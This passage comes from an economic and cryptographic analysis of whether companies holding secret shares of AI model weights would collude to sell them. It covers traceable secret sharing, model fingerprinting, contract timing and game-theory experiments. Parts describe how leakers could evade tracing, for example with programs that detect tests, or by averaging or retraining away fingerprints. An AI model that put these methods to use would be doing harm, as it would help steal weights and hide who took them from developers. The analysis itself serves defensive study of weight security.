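With these numbers, a host refuses if it believes the chance of the others leaking is below 73%. Above that, it would rather take the money, since it expects to lose the contract anyway. If all three hosts expect the others to leak, each has good reason to leak too, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. A buyer could encourage this expectation by telling each host that another has already agreed. With individual punishment, the expected loss of $348 million doesn't depend on what the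 other hosts do.

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, studies a variation in which the first party to prove that it knows something about the secret gets a reward and all the others pay a penalty. Colluders then race to report each other, and any who expect to lose have a reason not to join. The mechanism works if every group able to rebuild the secret contains at least two profit-seeking parties. Under 2-of-3 sharing, both leakers must therefore be profit-seeking, so one host acting for a hostile state would be enough to break the mechanism. The innocent third host would also pay the penalty.

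If the hosts sell the weights to an outside buyer and each sends its share straight to the buyer, neither host learns the weights, so neither can prove that it knows them. The race to report would then work only if the developer accepted other evidence, such as messages from the buyer.

Gong and colleagues' other solution restricts which groups can rebuild the secret. In one example, seven parties form seven groups of three, with any two parties belonging to exactly one group together, so identifying two leakers reveals the third. This arrangement is less reliable than ordinary 3-of-7 sharing, because the absence of certain sets of three parties can prevent the rest from rebuilding the secret, whereas ordinary sharing fails only when five are absent.

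### Cryptography that traces the sellers

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) starts from a situation very close to a leak by hosts. A collector advertises payment for shares and promises immunity. Each server disguises its share with a function the collector designed, and the collector feeds the disguised shares into a program that outputs the secret. Even if the owner obtained all of this, it couldn't prove which servers took part, because the owner could have produced the same material itself.

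The scheme gives every server a share in two parts. For one part, the server chooses a secret that the owner doesn't know, so the owner can't fabricate evidence against the server. The other part hides a secret that only the owner knows, which lets the owner trace the leak. A tracing procedure uses the collector's program and the submitted material to identify a server, and a court can check the evidence with a separate procedure.

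The scheme needs a threshold of at least four, so it wouldn't work with three hosts. It also needs the material that the servers submitted to the collector. Goyal and colleagues see no hope of finding a traitor without it. They suggest the owner might get it if the collector resells it, is arrested or was the owner's agent.

The last possibility would be useful even without any special cryptography. A developer could send agents to its hosts, posing as buyers. Suppose a host believes that a fraction g of all offers are traps, that accepting one costs it the contract and the payment, and that nobody ever traces a real sale. It refuses if

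gW ≥ (1 − g)L

In the running example, g must be at least 18%, or 22% if the agent must pay in advance and can't recover the money. A trap works if a single host hands over its share, so the developer can catch that host before any weights leak. Real buyers will try to show they are genuine, but it's hard to see how they could do this without giving the host, or an informer at the host, evidence against themselves.

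#### Tracing an incomplete set of shares

Later schemes need less evidence. Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* describes designs that Boneh, Partap and Rotem published in 2024. In these designs, a leaked program contains fewer shares than the threshold and outputs the secret when somebody supplies the missing ones. The owner can identify all the shares in the program from its outputs, without looking inside it, and can prove the result but cannot frame an innocent party. Each share is twice the size of the secret, whereas in the 2021 scheme it grows with the square of the secret's size, which would be unworkable for a trillion weights.

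In the three-host example, suppose the program contains host 1's share, which is 81 at position 1. The developer enters two made-up shares at position 5, with values 10 and 11. The program draws a line through host 1's point and each made-up point, and returns the starting heights, 23 and 48. These differ by 25 (modulo 101), which happens only if the hidden share is at position 1, so the share came from host 1. In the real scheme, the positions are random and secret, so a seller can't easily recognise a test.

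This could deter the first host that sells, because the developer might trace its share while the buyer is still looking for a second host. But once the buyer has two shares, it can rebuild the weights and delete everything else. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their setting and call tracing "meaningless" when enough servers can meet and reconstruct the secret themselves.

Tracing incomplete sets is also fragile. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it's easy to build programs that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and proposes stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier queries and could therefore detect that they were being tested.

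#### Tracing a complete decoder

Threshold traitor tracing deals with groups that do have enough shares. In the work by Boneh and colleagues, the parties jointly hold a decryption key, and a group of them sells a program that decrypts messages. If a whistleblower gives the owner access to the program, the owner can send it test messages and identify at least one member of the group. Finding one would be enough in the running example, because if the developer always caught exactly one of two leakers, chosen at random, each would face a q of 0.5.

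The method works only if the buyer needs a program that keeps decrypting. New encrypted transactions keep arriving on a blockchain, so a buyer who wants to read them needs such a program, called a decoder. The weights are a single secret, so even if the hosts held shares of a key to encrypted weights, they could decrypt the weights once and sell the result, which contains nothing to trace. Boneh and colleagues note that a group could also avoid tracing in their own case by keeping the decoder and selling an anonymous decryption service. They doubt that buyers would want this service, because the sellers would see each message first and could exploit it, but a buyer of weights has no such reason to insist on a decoder.

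Dziembowski and colleagues try to make pooling the shares automatically produce evidence. Recovering the secret in their scheme requires a huge number of hash computations. A single machine can do these quickly, but they assume that several parties can't do them fast enough under secure multiparty computation. Someone therefore has to handle the secret material directly, and at least one participant ends up with proof against another. The scheme also covers attempts to compute only partial information about the secret. That coverage seems self-defeating for hosting, because hosts answer users' requests by computing on the shared weights without rebuilding them. A scheme that makes such computations impractical or punishable would interfere with the service.

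### Marking the weights

None of these methods works on plain weights, so the evidence would have to be in the weights. A developer can train a model to give unusual answers to secret questions, with different questions for each copy. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers a model owner that gives each host its own fingerprinted copy. Ordinary threshold sharing rules this out, because the hosts all hold shares of the same copy.

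A developer could get round this by using four hosts in two fixed pairs. Hosts 1 and 2 would hold shares of one marked copy, and hosts 3 and 4 would hold shares of another. A leak would require both members of a pair, and the mark would identify the pair. One share from each pair together would be useless to a buyer. As with 2-of-3 sharing, the service would survive the loss of any one host.

Adding a fourth host might even save money. If the developer notices 80% of leaks and the mark always identifies the pair, q is 0.8, and each host needs a continuation value of $187.5 million to resist the $300 million offer. Four hosts need $750 million in total, compared with $900 million for three hosts at a q of 0.5. This comparison ignores the cost of running a second copy, which could be high for a method as slow as secret-shared inference.

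Leakers with access to both copies could try to blend them. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that several holders of marked image models can easily produce a new one whose fingerprint doesn't reliably match any of theirs, for example by averaging the parameters. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies models that several parties train together and finds that ordinary marks identify a single leaker well but fail when participants collude. Marks designed to resist collusion do better. *Scalable Fingerprinting* reports nearly perfect detection against several attacks by three colluding hosts when there are more than 2,048 fingerprints and each copy contains a random quarter of them.

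With two fixed pairs, blending requires all four hosts, who would have to split the price. The more serious risk is that the buyer removes the mark by training the model further, which attackers are expected to try, according to *BlackCATT*. The developer also needs access to the suspected model to ask it the secret questions. Marking can raise b considerably, but it does little to raise a when the buyer keeps the model to itself.

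### When the leak itself reduces hosting income

The condition so far leaves out the rent that hosts can lose after a leak, especially a public one, even if nobody identifies them. Let c be the fraction of future rents that the hosts lose when the developer learns of a leak but can't identify the leakers. The condition becomes

a[b + (1 − b)c]W + abF ≥ L

Suppose the developer notices 40% of leaks and identifies the hosts in 30% of those. Then q is 0.12, and without a fine the expected loss is $84 million, so the hosts leak. If every leak the developer notices also halves the remaining hosts' rents, the expected loss rises to $181 million, and the hosts don't leak.

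After a public release, a is close to 1. Losing 22% of future rents would then outweigh a payment of $150 million, even if the developer could not identify anyone. This threat is more credible than a promise to dismiss everyone, because the developer only has to stop paying for something it no longer needs. After a secret sale, however, the developer may never hear of the leak, and if it does, it may keep paying the hosts to stop the weights from spreading further. In either case the innocent host suffers too, which creates the same problem as dismissing everyone. c is small if the developer keeps its hosts on for later models that provide most of their future rents.

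### What known leaks suggest about q

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights came from people who had received complete copies from a developer. Neither involved secret shares, but both show what happens after weights leak.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The leak was public, so a was effectively 1, but nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who has faced no known consequences. Meta asked websites to remove copies and kept giving researchers access. In July it released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a fairly permissive licence.

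In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. He said the leaked copy was watermarked, which may be how Mistral found the source, though he didn't say. Mistral didn't name the customer or the employee, and any penalty remained private. Mensch jokingly suggested that the user credit Mistral, and he didn't demand that the upload come down.

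One identification in two cases would put b at 0.5, and a developer would then need to notice 43% of leaks to deter the hosts in the running example. Two cases can't support an estimate, and both differ from secret-shared hosting. Attribution should be easier for a developer with only three companies to investigate than it was for Meta, which had a long list of possible leakers. But Mistral could mark a customer's copy to help trace a leak, which ordinary threshold sharing doesn't allow.

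The bigger problem is that both leakers published the weights, so we can't tell from these cases how often a developer would notice a private sale. No hosting company is publicly known to have leaked a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. That could be because hosts are honest, or because weights were sold privately and a buyer who has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them has a strong reason to keep quiet.

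## What happens as the hosting contract nears its end?

Every calculation so far has treated the hosting contract as open-ended, apart from a chance of early termination. Most of the disclosed agreements between developers and cloud companies run for five to ten years. As the end date approaches, a host has fewer payments left to lose, while a buyer may want its share as much as before. (Formulas and dollar figures without a named author are again new derivations.)

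### How much income is left to lose

Suppose N quarters remain after the present one, so a host that leaks now risks N future rents. Without a fine, honesty is at least as good as leaking now if

q·m·δ(1 − δ^N)/(1 − δ) ≥ L

The only change from the open-ended condition is the factor 1 − δ^N, the fraction of the open-ended continuation value still ahead of the host. The factor is close to 1 when many quarters remain and shrinks to zero as the contract runs out.

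In the running example, a host needs at least $300 million of future rents to stay honest, and it has that much only while 20 or more quarters remain. If the developer were certain to catch the leakers, nine quarters would be enough. Even then, a two-year contract fails the condition from the first day, because the rents from the seven quarters after the first are worth only $125 million.

In the last quarter, N is zero and so is the left side. A higher rent, a better investigation or a more patient host doesn't help then, because the host has already earned everything the contract will pay.

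### The best time to leak

A host that fails this condition would rather leak now than never, but it may do better still by leaking later. *When One Leak Pays Forever* proves that if a group can leak only once, any plan to cheat is a choice of date. Lin and colleagues use a fixed penalty, but the same approach works when the penalty is the loss of the remaining rents.

Assume that the buyer's offer stays at $300 million throughout. (An offer that falls as the model ages would change the timing.) By waiting one quarter, a host no longer puts the next quarter's rent at risk, which saves it qmδ on average. It also receives L a quarter later, which costs it (1 − δ)L. Waiting pays if

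qmδ > (1 − δ)L

In the running example, waiting saves $9.7 million and costs $4.2 million, so the host waits. The comparison is the same in every quarter, so it keeps waiting until the last one. The table shows what each plan is worth today, compared with never leaking:

| Quarters left after this one | Expected loss of rent from leaking now | Net gain from leaking now | Net gain from leaking in the last quarter |
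|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $150 million | $150 million |
| 3 | $28 million | $122 million | $138 million |
| 7 | $63 million | $87 million | $123 million |
| 11 | $93 million | $57 million | $110 million |
| 19 | $145 million | $5 million | $88 million |
| 39 | $233 million | −$83 million | $50 million |

At the start of a two-year contract, with seven quarters left after the current one, a host would gain $87 million by leaking immediately and $123 million by waiting until the last quarter. The developer should therefore expect almost two years of good behaviour and then a leak. In a ten-year contract, leaking on the first day would lose the host $83 million, but planning to leak at the end is still worth $50 million. A developer that checked only whether its hosts would leak immediately would wrongly conclude that the ten-year contract was safe.

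A host that would stay honest in an open-ended contract waits until the last quarter of a fixed one to leak, because the conditions for staying honest and for waiting are algebraically the same. Any other host leaks at once. Without a fine or some other loss, future hosting income can only postpone the leak in a fixed contract.

The reverse happens in the fixed-length version of Lin and colleagues' model. With T rounds of equal value and no discounting, a permanent key leaked in round t is worth T − t + 1 rounds, so a leak is most valuable in the first round. The key has nothing to decrypt after the service closes, and the penalty stays the same throughout. Model weights, however, remain useful after the hosting contract ends, and the penalty for leaking them shrinks with every payment the host receives.

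When investigations are slow, the danger of a leak comes earlier in the contract. If the developer needs an extra year to trace a leak and dismiss the hosts, the hosts have nothing to lose by leaking in the last five quarters. In a two-year contract, the best time to leak becomes the fourth quarter, and the plan to leak is worth $138 million at the start of the contract instead of $123 million.

### Shares held after the last payment

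A host can keep a copy of its share when the contract ends. The developer can require deletion, but it's hard to prove that no copy remains. The host could therefore sell its share years later, as long as somebody still wants the weights and another former host will join in.

After the last payment, a host stays honest only if qF ≥ L, where F now includes any other business the host would lose if a leak were traced to it. In the running example, F must be at least $300 million. Delaying a sale beyond the last quarter costs the host about $4 million a quarter and saves no rent, so a host that fears no fine would sell as soon as the payments ended. A host that does fear a fine might wait until access logs have expired and witnesses have left.

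Replacing hosts one at a time also increases the number of companies that can leak. In the earlier three-host example, the shares were points on the line 37 + 44x. Suppose the developer replaces hosts 1 and 2 with hosts 4 and 5, and gives the new hosts the next points on the same line, 11 and 55. Hosts 1 and 2 can still recover the weight from their old shares, 81 and 24, and neither has a contract to lose. The developer now pays only three of the five companies that could leak. Share refresh would prevent this if enough former hosts had deleted their old shares.

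### Why cooperation unravels in the textbook

Game theorists have long known that a fixed end can destroy cooperation well before it arrives. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with shops in several towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. The chain can respond to a newcomer with a price war, which hurts both but might deter the others.

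In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it doesn't fight. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the second-to-last town would frighten nobody either, and the chain gives in there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten's "paradox" is the gap between this logic and how he expected well-informed players to behave.

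The repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels from its last round in the same way, but not every game of fixed length does. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves that, under weak conditions, a long enough game can sustain almost any average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can force on them. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet those conditions because it has only one equilibrium when played once, so the players can't reward or punish each other in the last round.

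Cooperation in rational secret sharing breaks down for the same reason when the number of rounds is known. One party withholds cooperation early because it expects the other to do so later. *Repeated rational secret sharing, revisited* shows that the parties can still cooperate if they are unsure what type of player they face.

Expecting a leak in the last quarter doesn't lead hosts to leak earlier if the developer has to keep paying. Suppose everyone expects the hosts to leak in quarter eight, the last of the contract. The developer still owes rent for that quarter, and a host that leaks in quarter seven would lose it, so the host waits. The host is like a player whose opponent follows a fixed rule. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, consider a computer that cooperates until the human cheats and then never cooperates again. They note that a human who knows this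 rule and the number of rounds does best by cheating only in the last round.

The developer's threat shares one weakness with the chain's. Replacing a host is expensive, and near the end of a contract it saves the developer only one or two payments, so the developer might prefer to let the contract run out. A developer that intends to hire hosts again has more reason to dismiss a leaker promptly, because future hosts may be watching.

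### A developer that ends contracts early

Unravelling can return if the developer tries to act before the expected leak. Suppose it could end a two-year contract after quarter seven and make all the shares useless. It would want to, because otherwise the hosts would leak in quarter eight. But hosts that foresee the early end will treat quarter seven as the last and leak then. The developer would therefore have to stop after quarter six, and the hosts would leak in that quarter instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so either the hosts leak in the first quarter or there is no contract.

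Leaking one quarter earlier lowers a host's gain by about $5.5 million, but a host that waits too long loses the entire $150 million sale. A host would therefore leak earlier even if it only suspected that the developer was about to act.

The developer could end the contract on a random date so that the hosts wouldn't know when to leak, but this could itself cause a leak. As with any other risk of losing the contract, the host in the running example leaks at once if each quarter carries more than a 3.6% chance that the contract ends and the shares become useless before the next quarter.

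If the hosts can still use their shares after the contract, ending it early does not protect the weights. The developer saves some rent, but the hosts sooner reach the point where they have no more hosting income to lose. A non-cancellable contract helps because the hosts need not fear a sudden loss of income, though the developer also has to promise not to withdraw the shares without warning.

### Rival pairs of hosts

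The hosts might also leak early to avoid being left out of a sale. If two of the three shares are enough to reconstruct the weights, a buyer needs only two hosts, and the third gets nothing. If all three are willing to sell in the last quarter and the buyer chooses at random, each has a two-in-three chance of taking part. Two hosts who sell together a quarter earlier are certain to get the money.

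Assume that there is one buyer, that it pays $300 million whenever the sale happens, and that the host left out keeps its contract. One quarter before the end, a host that waits has a chance s of taking part in the later sale. It should wait only if

s ≥ (L − qmδ)/(δL)

In the running example this is 96%. A host that sees even a 5% chance of missing the sale would rather sell now, because selling now risks only one more payment.

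The same comparison applies to earlier quarters, but it favors waiting when many rents remain, because selling early is then worth less to a host than a two-in-three chance of a better deal next quarter. With the running example's numbers, the race starts when 17 quarters remain after the present one. In a ten-year contract, competition between pairs therefore moves the leak from the last quarter to more than four years before the end. In a two-year contract, the hosts leak immediately.

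These numbers depend on strong assumptions, and there doesn't seem to be a general solution. Lin and colleagues include the chance that another group sells first, but they treat that chance as given. They leave the full race between overlapping groups as an open problem, which is hard to solve because each group's best date to sell depends on when it expects the others to sell.

A buyer might also prefer to stop the race. When three hosts compete for two places, the buyer can push the price down towards what the hosts expect to lose, which is least in the last quarter. Even at a fixed price, the buyer and a chosen pair of hosts would jointly gain from waiting, because each quarter's delay saves the pair about $19 million in expected rent and costs the buyer only $8.4 million, if that is what a quarter's use of the weights is worth to it. The buyer could pay the pair a deposit and arrange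 to collect the shares at the end of the contract. But it would have to trust both hosts to honour an illegal agreement, and the excluded host could still offer one of them a better deal with another buyer.

Requiring all three shares would remove the race, because no smaller group could sell first. The hosts could still agree to leak together in the last quarter.

### Uncertain end dates

A common reply to backward induction is that real relationships have no known last round. If a contract has no end date and the same chance of ending every quarter, the host has no final quarter to wait for. An open-ended contract like this helps the developer only if the end of the contract also makes the host's share useless.

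Suppose the contract has a 25% chance of ending each year, and the hosts can still sell their shares afterwards. As shown earlier for the same termination risk, a host that leaks now gains $150 million and loses an expected $95 million, so leaking now is worth $55 million more than never leaking. But staying honest until the contract ends and then selling is worth $106 million more than never leaking, so the host waits. The leak therefore happens when the contract ends, after about three and a half years on average.

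What the hosts do depends on both the chance of termination and what happens to their shares:

| Chance each quarter that the contract ends | Hosts can still sell their shares afterwards | Shares become useless without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | They leak when the contract ends | They don't leak |
| Above 3.6% | They leak when the contract ends | They leak at once |

If the chance of the contract ending is above 57% a quarter, the hosts leak immediately even when they can keep their shares. The table also assumes that at least two hosts' contracts end together. If only one host leaves, it may have nothing to lose, but its partner still has an expected loss, which could be enough to keep the pair from leaking.

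Only one of the four cases is safe, and advance notice can make even that one unsafe. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, for example, lets either side end it with 90 days' notice. If a developer must give that much notice, the hosts will know they are in their last quarter and can leak the weights before their shares become useless. To protect the weights by keeping the hosts uncertain about the end date, the developer would have to stop the service and withdraw the shares on the same day. Most hosts would probably want a high price to accept that.

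### The hope of renewal

A host may behave well in its last quarter because it hopes for another contract. Suppose a traced leaker can't renew, and an honest host renews on the same terms with probability ρ at the end of every term. For now, assume also that a host that isn't renewed can no longer use its share. In the running example, the lowest ρ that prevents a leak in the last quarter is:

- 79% for two-year contracts
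- 64% for five-year contracts
- 53% for ten-year contracts

When contract terms are longer, a lower chance of renewal is enough to deter a leak, because each term puts more income at stake. The host must also expect renewals beyond the next one. A guaranteed second contract of two years, with nothing after it, would put only $71 million of expected income at risk, less than half of what the host would gain from a leak.

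The renewed contract must also pay an economic rent, which competitive bidding could remove, and the developer must still want secret-shared hosting when the contract comes up for renewal. If a host's share still works after it loses the renewal, the host still has a reason to sell it, so renewal protects the weights only while the developer keeps renewing.

### Can a reputation prevent a last-quarter leak?

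*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) gives the best-known explanation of cooperation before a fixed end. It assumes a small probability ε that one player, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Otherwise, Row is a calculating opportunist. The other player, Column, doesn't know which kind of Row it faces.

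An opportunistic Row now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If it cheats after Column has cooperated, it reveals that it isn't a tit-for-tat player, and both players cheat from then on. As long as it keeps imitating, Column has a reason to cooperate. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that depends on ε but not on the length of the game, so in a very long game the players cooperate in most rounds.

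The proof gives a formula for how early cheating could start. Let mutual cooperation pay 1 per round and mutual cheating 0, and let a lone cheater get a and its victim b. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, nobody cheats while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε

rounds remain. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and ε = 10%, this is 73 rounds. A ten-year contract has only 40 quarters, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it at these values. The limit is loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out. If Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula gives 10 rounds, although Column should cheat only in the last.

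If the only uncertainty is about payoffs in a single round, such as whether the other player enjoys cooperating, cooperation can arise only if both players are unsure about each other. Even then, the game also has equilibria without cooperation. So it isn't enough for a developer to believe that one of its hosts might be honest by nature.

A more basic problem for hosting is that reputation in this model delays cheating until near the end, and a firm contract already gives a host a reason to delay. An opportunistic host can behave perfectly for seven quarters and then sell its share in the eighth. Past good conduct is weak evidence of how a host will act in the last quarter, because honest and opportunistic hosts act the same until then.

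The host's reputation with its other customers is more useful, because the host can still lose it in the last quarter and afterwards. Like a fine, though, it deters leaks only if the developer has a good chance of tracing them.

### What people do when they know the end

Laboratory experiments have tested whether a known end changes behaviour. In Dal Bó's experiment, 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas, never meeting the same partner in more than one game. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after every round decided whether the game continued. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds, which was set to match the average length of the random games. Participants earned about $19 on average, and in one version, cheating on a partner who also cheated earned 12.5 cents more than cooperating.

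In games with a known length of four rounds, 34.6% of choices were cooperative in the first round but only 10.6% in the last, about the same as in single-round games. When the die gave a three-in-four chance of another round, cooperation was 46.2% in the first round and 34.6% in the fourth. These figures leave out each group's first three games, when people were still learning. The known end therefore reduced cooperation from the start, but most in the last round.

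Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how behaviour in longer games changes with experience. They reanalysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. Earlier findings seemed contradictory because people sometimes learned to cheat earlier and sometimes later. Embrey and colleagues found two processes. At first, people switch between cooperating and cheating. With practice, they learn to cooperate until a chosen round, as long as their partner also cooperates, and then cheat, which reduces early cheating. Once they play this way, the first round of cheating gradually moves earlier.

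In the older experiments, average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in shorter ones. In most versions, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to that level, but the breakdown spread to earlier rounds only slowly. In simulations based on how the participants learned, some games still had noticeable cooperation after long practice, although it kept declining.

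Two other experiments bear on why people cooperate before the end. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model by Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behaviour well. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked participants what they expected their partners to do. The participants' expectations were mostly accurate, and they expected cooperation to develop differently in games with known and unknown ends. Hosts would probably also foresee each other's temptation in the last quarter, which makes a race between pairs more plausible.

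The experiment by Duffy and colleagues most closely resembles a host's decision, because participants played against a computer and knew its rule. Each game had a fixed, known chance of continuing after every round, and the best plan was either to cooperate throughout or to cheat throughout, depending on that chance. Only 1% to 3% of participants followed the best plan in every game. Many cooperated at first, then cheated in a round they apparently guessed would be the last, and they did this more often with experience. A host might similarly guess that a contract is about to end, even if the real chance of that hasn't changed.

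### From students to companies

These studies are good evidence that a known end makes people cheat more, but a developer can't use their percentages to predict how many hosts will leak. The students gained a few cents and broke no rule, while a host in the running example would gain $150 million and commit a serious breach of contract, probably a crime. A leak would also need several people inside each host, any of whom might refuse or report it. These differences suggest that companies would leak less often than students cheat.

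Companies can also plan better than students because they have lawyers, analysts and years to prepare. The errors that kept some participants cooperating in finite games may therefore be rarer among hosts. The reasoning is also easier for a host, which only has to notice that its last payment is safe, whereas backward induction through ten rounds takes practice.

The experiments by Dal Bó and by Embrey and colleagues are most informative about this last step, because even people who had cooperated earlier rarely did so in the final round. A developer can reasonably hope that many companies would still refuse to sell, out of honesty or fear of prosecution, but the hosting income will have run out by then and won't give them a reason to refuse.

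## What happens as the model becomes obsolete?

A host in the last quarter of a two-year contract gains $150 million by leaking only if a buyer still pays $300 million for weights that are nearly two years old. Obsolescence, the loss of a model's value as better or cheaper ones appear, lowers that price. It also lowers the rent, because a developer has less reason to pay for careful hosting of a model that few customers use. A leak becomes more or less tempting with age depending on which of the two falls faster. (Formulas and dollar figures without a named author are again new derivations.)

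Obsolescence lowers the leak price of a new model too, because the buyer can anticipate it. A buyer that would pay $300 million for weights that never age would pay only about $38 million if their use value shrank by 20% a quarter. To offer $300 million for weights that age this quickly, a buyer would have to gain about $67 million from them in the first quarter.

### Two rates of decline

Let the rent fall at rate μ and the leak price at rate γ, and let r be the hosts' discount rate, all per quarter and compounded continuously. After t quarters, the rent is m₀e^(−μt) and the leak price is P₀e^(−γt). A shrinking rent is worth as much as a constant one discounted at r + μ. In an open-ended contract with no fine, a group of k identical hosts therefore stays honest at date t if

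q·k·m₀·e^(−μt)/(r + μ) ≥ P₀·e^(−γt)

A falling rent does harm from the first day because the hosts take future rent into account. In the running example, the left side starts at $300 million or more only if μ is at most 3.8% a quarter. This is close to the 3.6% chance of termination that these hosts could tolerate in the earlier calculation, because a rent that shrinks steadily is worth about the same on average as one that might vanish.

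If the leak price falls faster than the rent, the condition gets easier to meet as time passes. Hosts then leak at once or never. If the rent falls faster, hosts that start out honest reach a date when the two sides are equal:

t* = ln[q·k·m₀/((r + μ)P₀)]/(μ − γ)

They won't leak on that date, because the gain is still zero. Waiting a little longer spares them the rent they would have put at risk, and costs them interest plus the fall in the leak price. They keep waiting while q·k·m₀·e^(−μt) is greater than (r + γ)P₀·e^(−γt), so the best date to leak is

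ln[q·k·m₀/((r + γ)P₀)]/(μ − γ)

This is always later than t*. If the formula gives a negative number, the hosts leak immediately. The running example gives four different outcomes:

| Rent falls per quarter | Leak price falls per quarter | Each host's gain from leaking today | When a leak pays | When the hosts leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | −$21 million | Never | Never |
| 3% | 1% | −$21 million | After 1.7 years | After 6.9 years |
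| 10% | 20% | $72 million | For the first 1.6 years | At once |
| 10% | 3% | $72 million | Always | After about 6 months |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. A developer that checks the condition when it signs the contract would find that its hosts lose money by leaking, but this would stop being true after almost two years.

The table takes today's leak price of $300 million as given. If that price instead comes from the model's use value to the buyer, and that value falls at the same rate as the rent, the rate of decline cancels out of the condition, as the discount rate did.

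### A falling price in a two-year contract

With a constant leak price, the hosts in a two-year contract wait until the last quarter to leak. Suppose the price now falls by 20% a quarter while the rent stays at $20 million. The table shows what each plan is worth to a host at the start:

| Quarters the host waits | Leak price stays at $300 million | Leak price falls 20% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $87 million | $87 million |
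| 1 | $93 million | $64 million |
| 3 | $104 million | $36 million |
| 5 | $114 million | $26 million |
| 7 (the last quarter) | $123 million | $26 million |

Leaking at once still gains $87 million, but waiting until the last quarter now gains only $26 million, so the leak moves from the end of the contract to the beginning. A fall of about 4.8% a quarter is enough to cause this change. An early leak is worse for the developer than a late one because the buyer gets the weights when they are worth most.

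The same decline makes longer contracts safer. In a ten-year contract, where leaking on the first day doesn't pay, it reduces the value of planning to leak in the last quarter from $50 million to about $8,000.

But this result assumes that the developer pays the same rent for ten years on one ageing model. A real ten-year contract would cover a series of models, and the leak price would rise again whenever the hosts received shares of a new one. The leak price at the end of the contract therefore depends on the age of the newest model the hosts hold. If each model is worth $300 million on arrival and the last one arrives a year before the final quarter, two hosts can still sell it for about $123 million when they have no rent left to lose.

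### How fast the leak price falls

The 20% figure is invented, and no public price series for stolen weights exists to replace it. The nearest evidence is how soon a buyer could get an equally good model elsewhere.

Frontier models lose first place quickly. Epoch AI ranks them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes fall within the margin of error, so the true leads are somewhat longer.

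Stolen weights still have some value after their model loses first place, because the new leader is usually another closed model whose weights the buyer can't download either. A better measure of how long they stay valuable is the time until an open-weight model, which anyone can download, catches up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Edwards and Emberson at Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked back to the last date when the overall leader was not significantly better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked for the first closed model to reach the same score. Mozilla, which promotes open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public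 benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 if the open model must have the higher score |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |

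The private benchmarks deserve extra weight, since developers may tune their models to public tests. Edwards and Emberson's method also tends to give a short lag, because it counts an open model as caught up if the model has a 5% chance of being better. They put the gap at 8 ECI points. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so open models would need about seven months to cover the gap at that pace.

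Suppose a buyer cares only about its lead over the best free model, and this lead shrinks steadily to nothing over seven months. A decline of 20% a quarter is then too slow, because the remaining value of the weights falls by about two thirds in the first quarter and by 98% within two. Even if each month of leading is worth the same until the free model catches up, the weights lose more than 40% of their value in the first quarter.

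A buyer that wants to cut its AI bill looks at prices instead. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks. It fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on doctoral-level science questions. Even the slowest rate is a fall of 42% a quarter. The fastest declines were recent and may not last. Epoch AI also finds that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match a frontier model within about a year, at which point a buyer gains little from owning the larger model.

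Some buyers won't accept open models as substitutes. The best can be too large for a single server, and those that fit are further behind. A company might also prefer a stolen copy of the model its software already uses. Even so, the commercial leak price seems more likely to halve within a quarter or two than to hold steady for two years.

### How fast the rent falls

The rent depends first on the contract. A fixed payment stays the same until the contract ends, whatever happens to the model. If the developer pays according to use, or renegotiates every year, the rent changes with what customers will pay.

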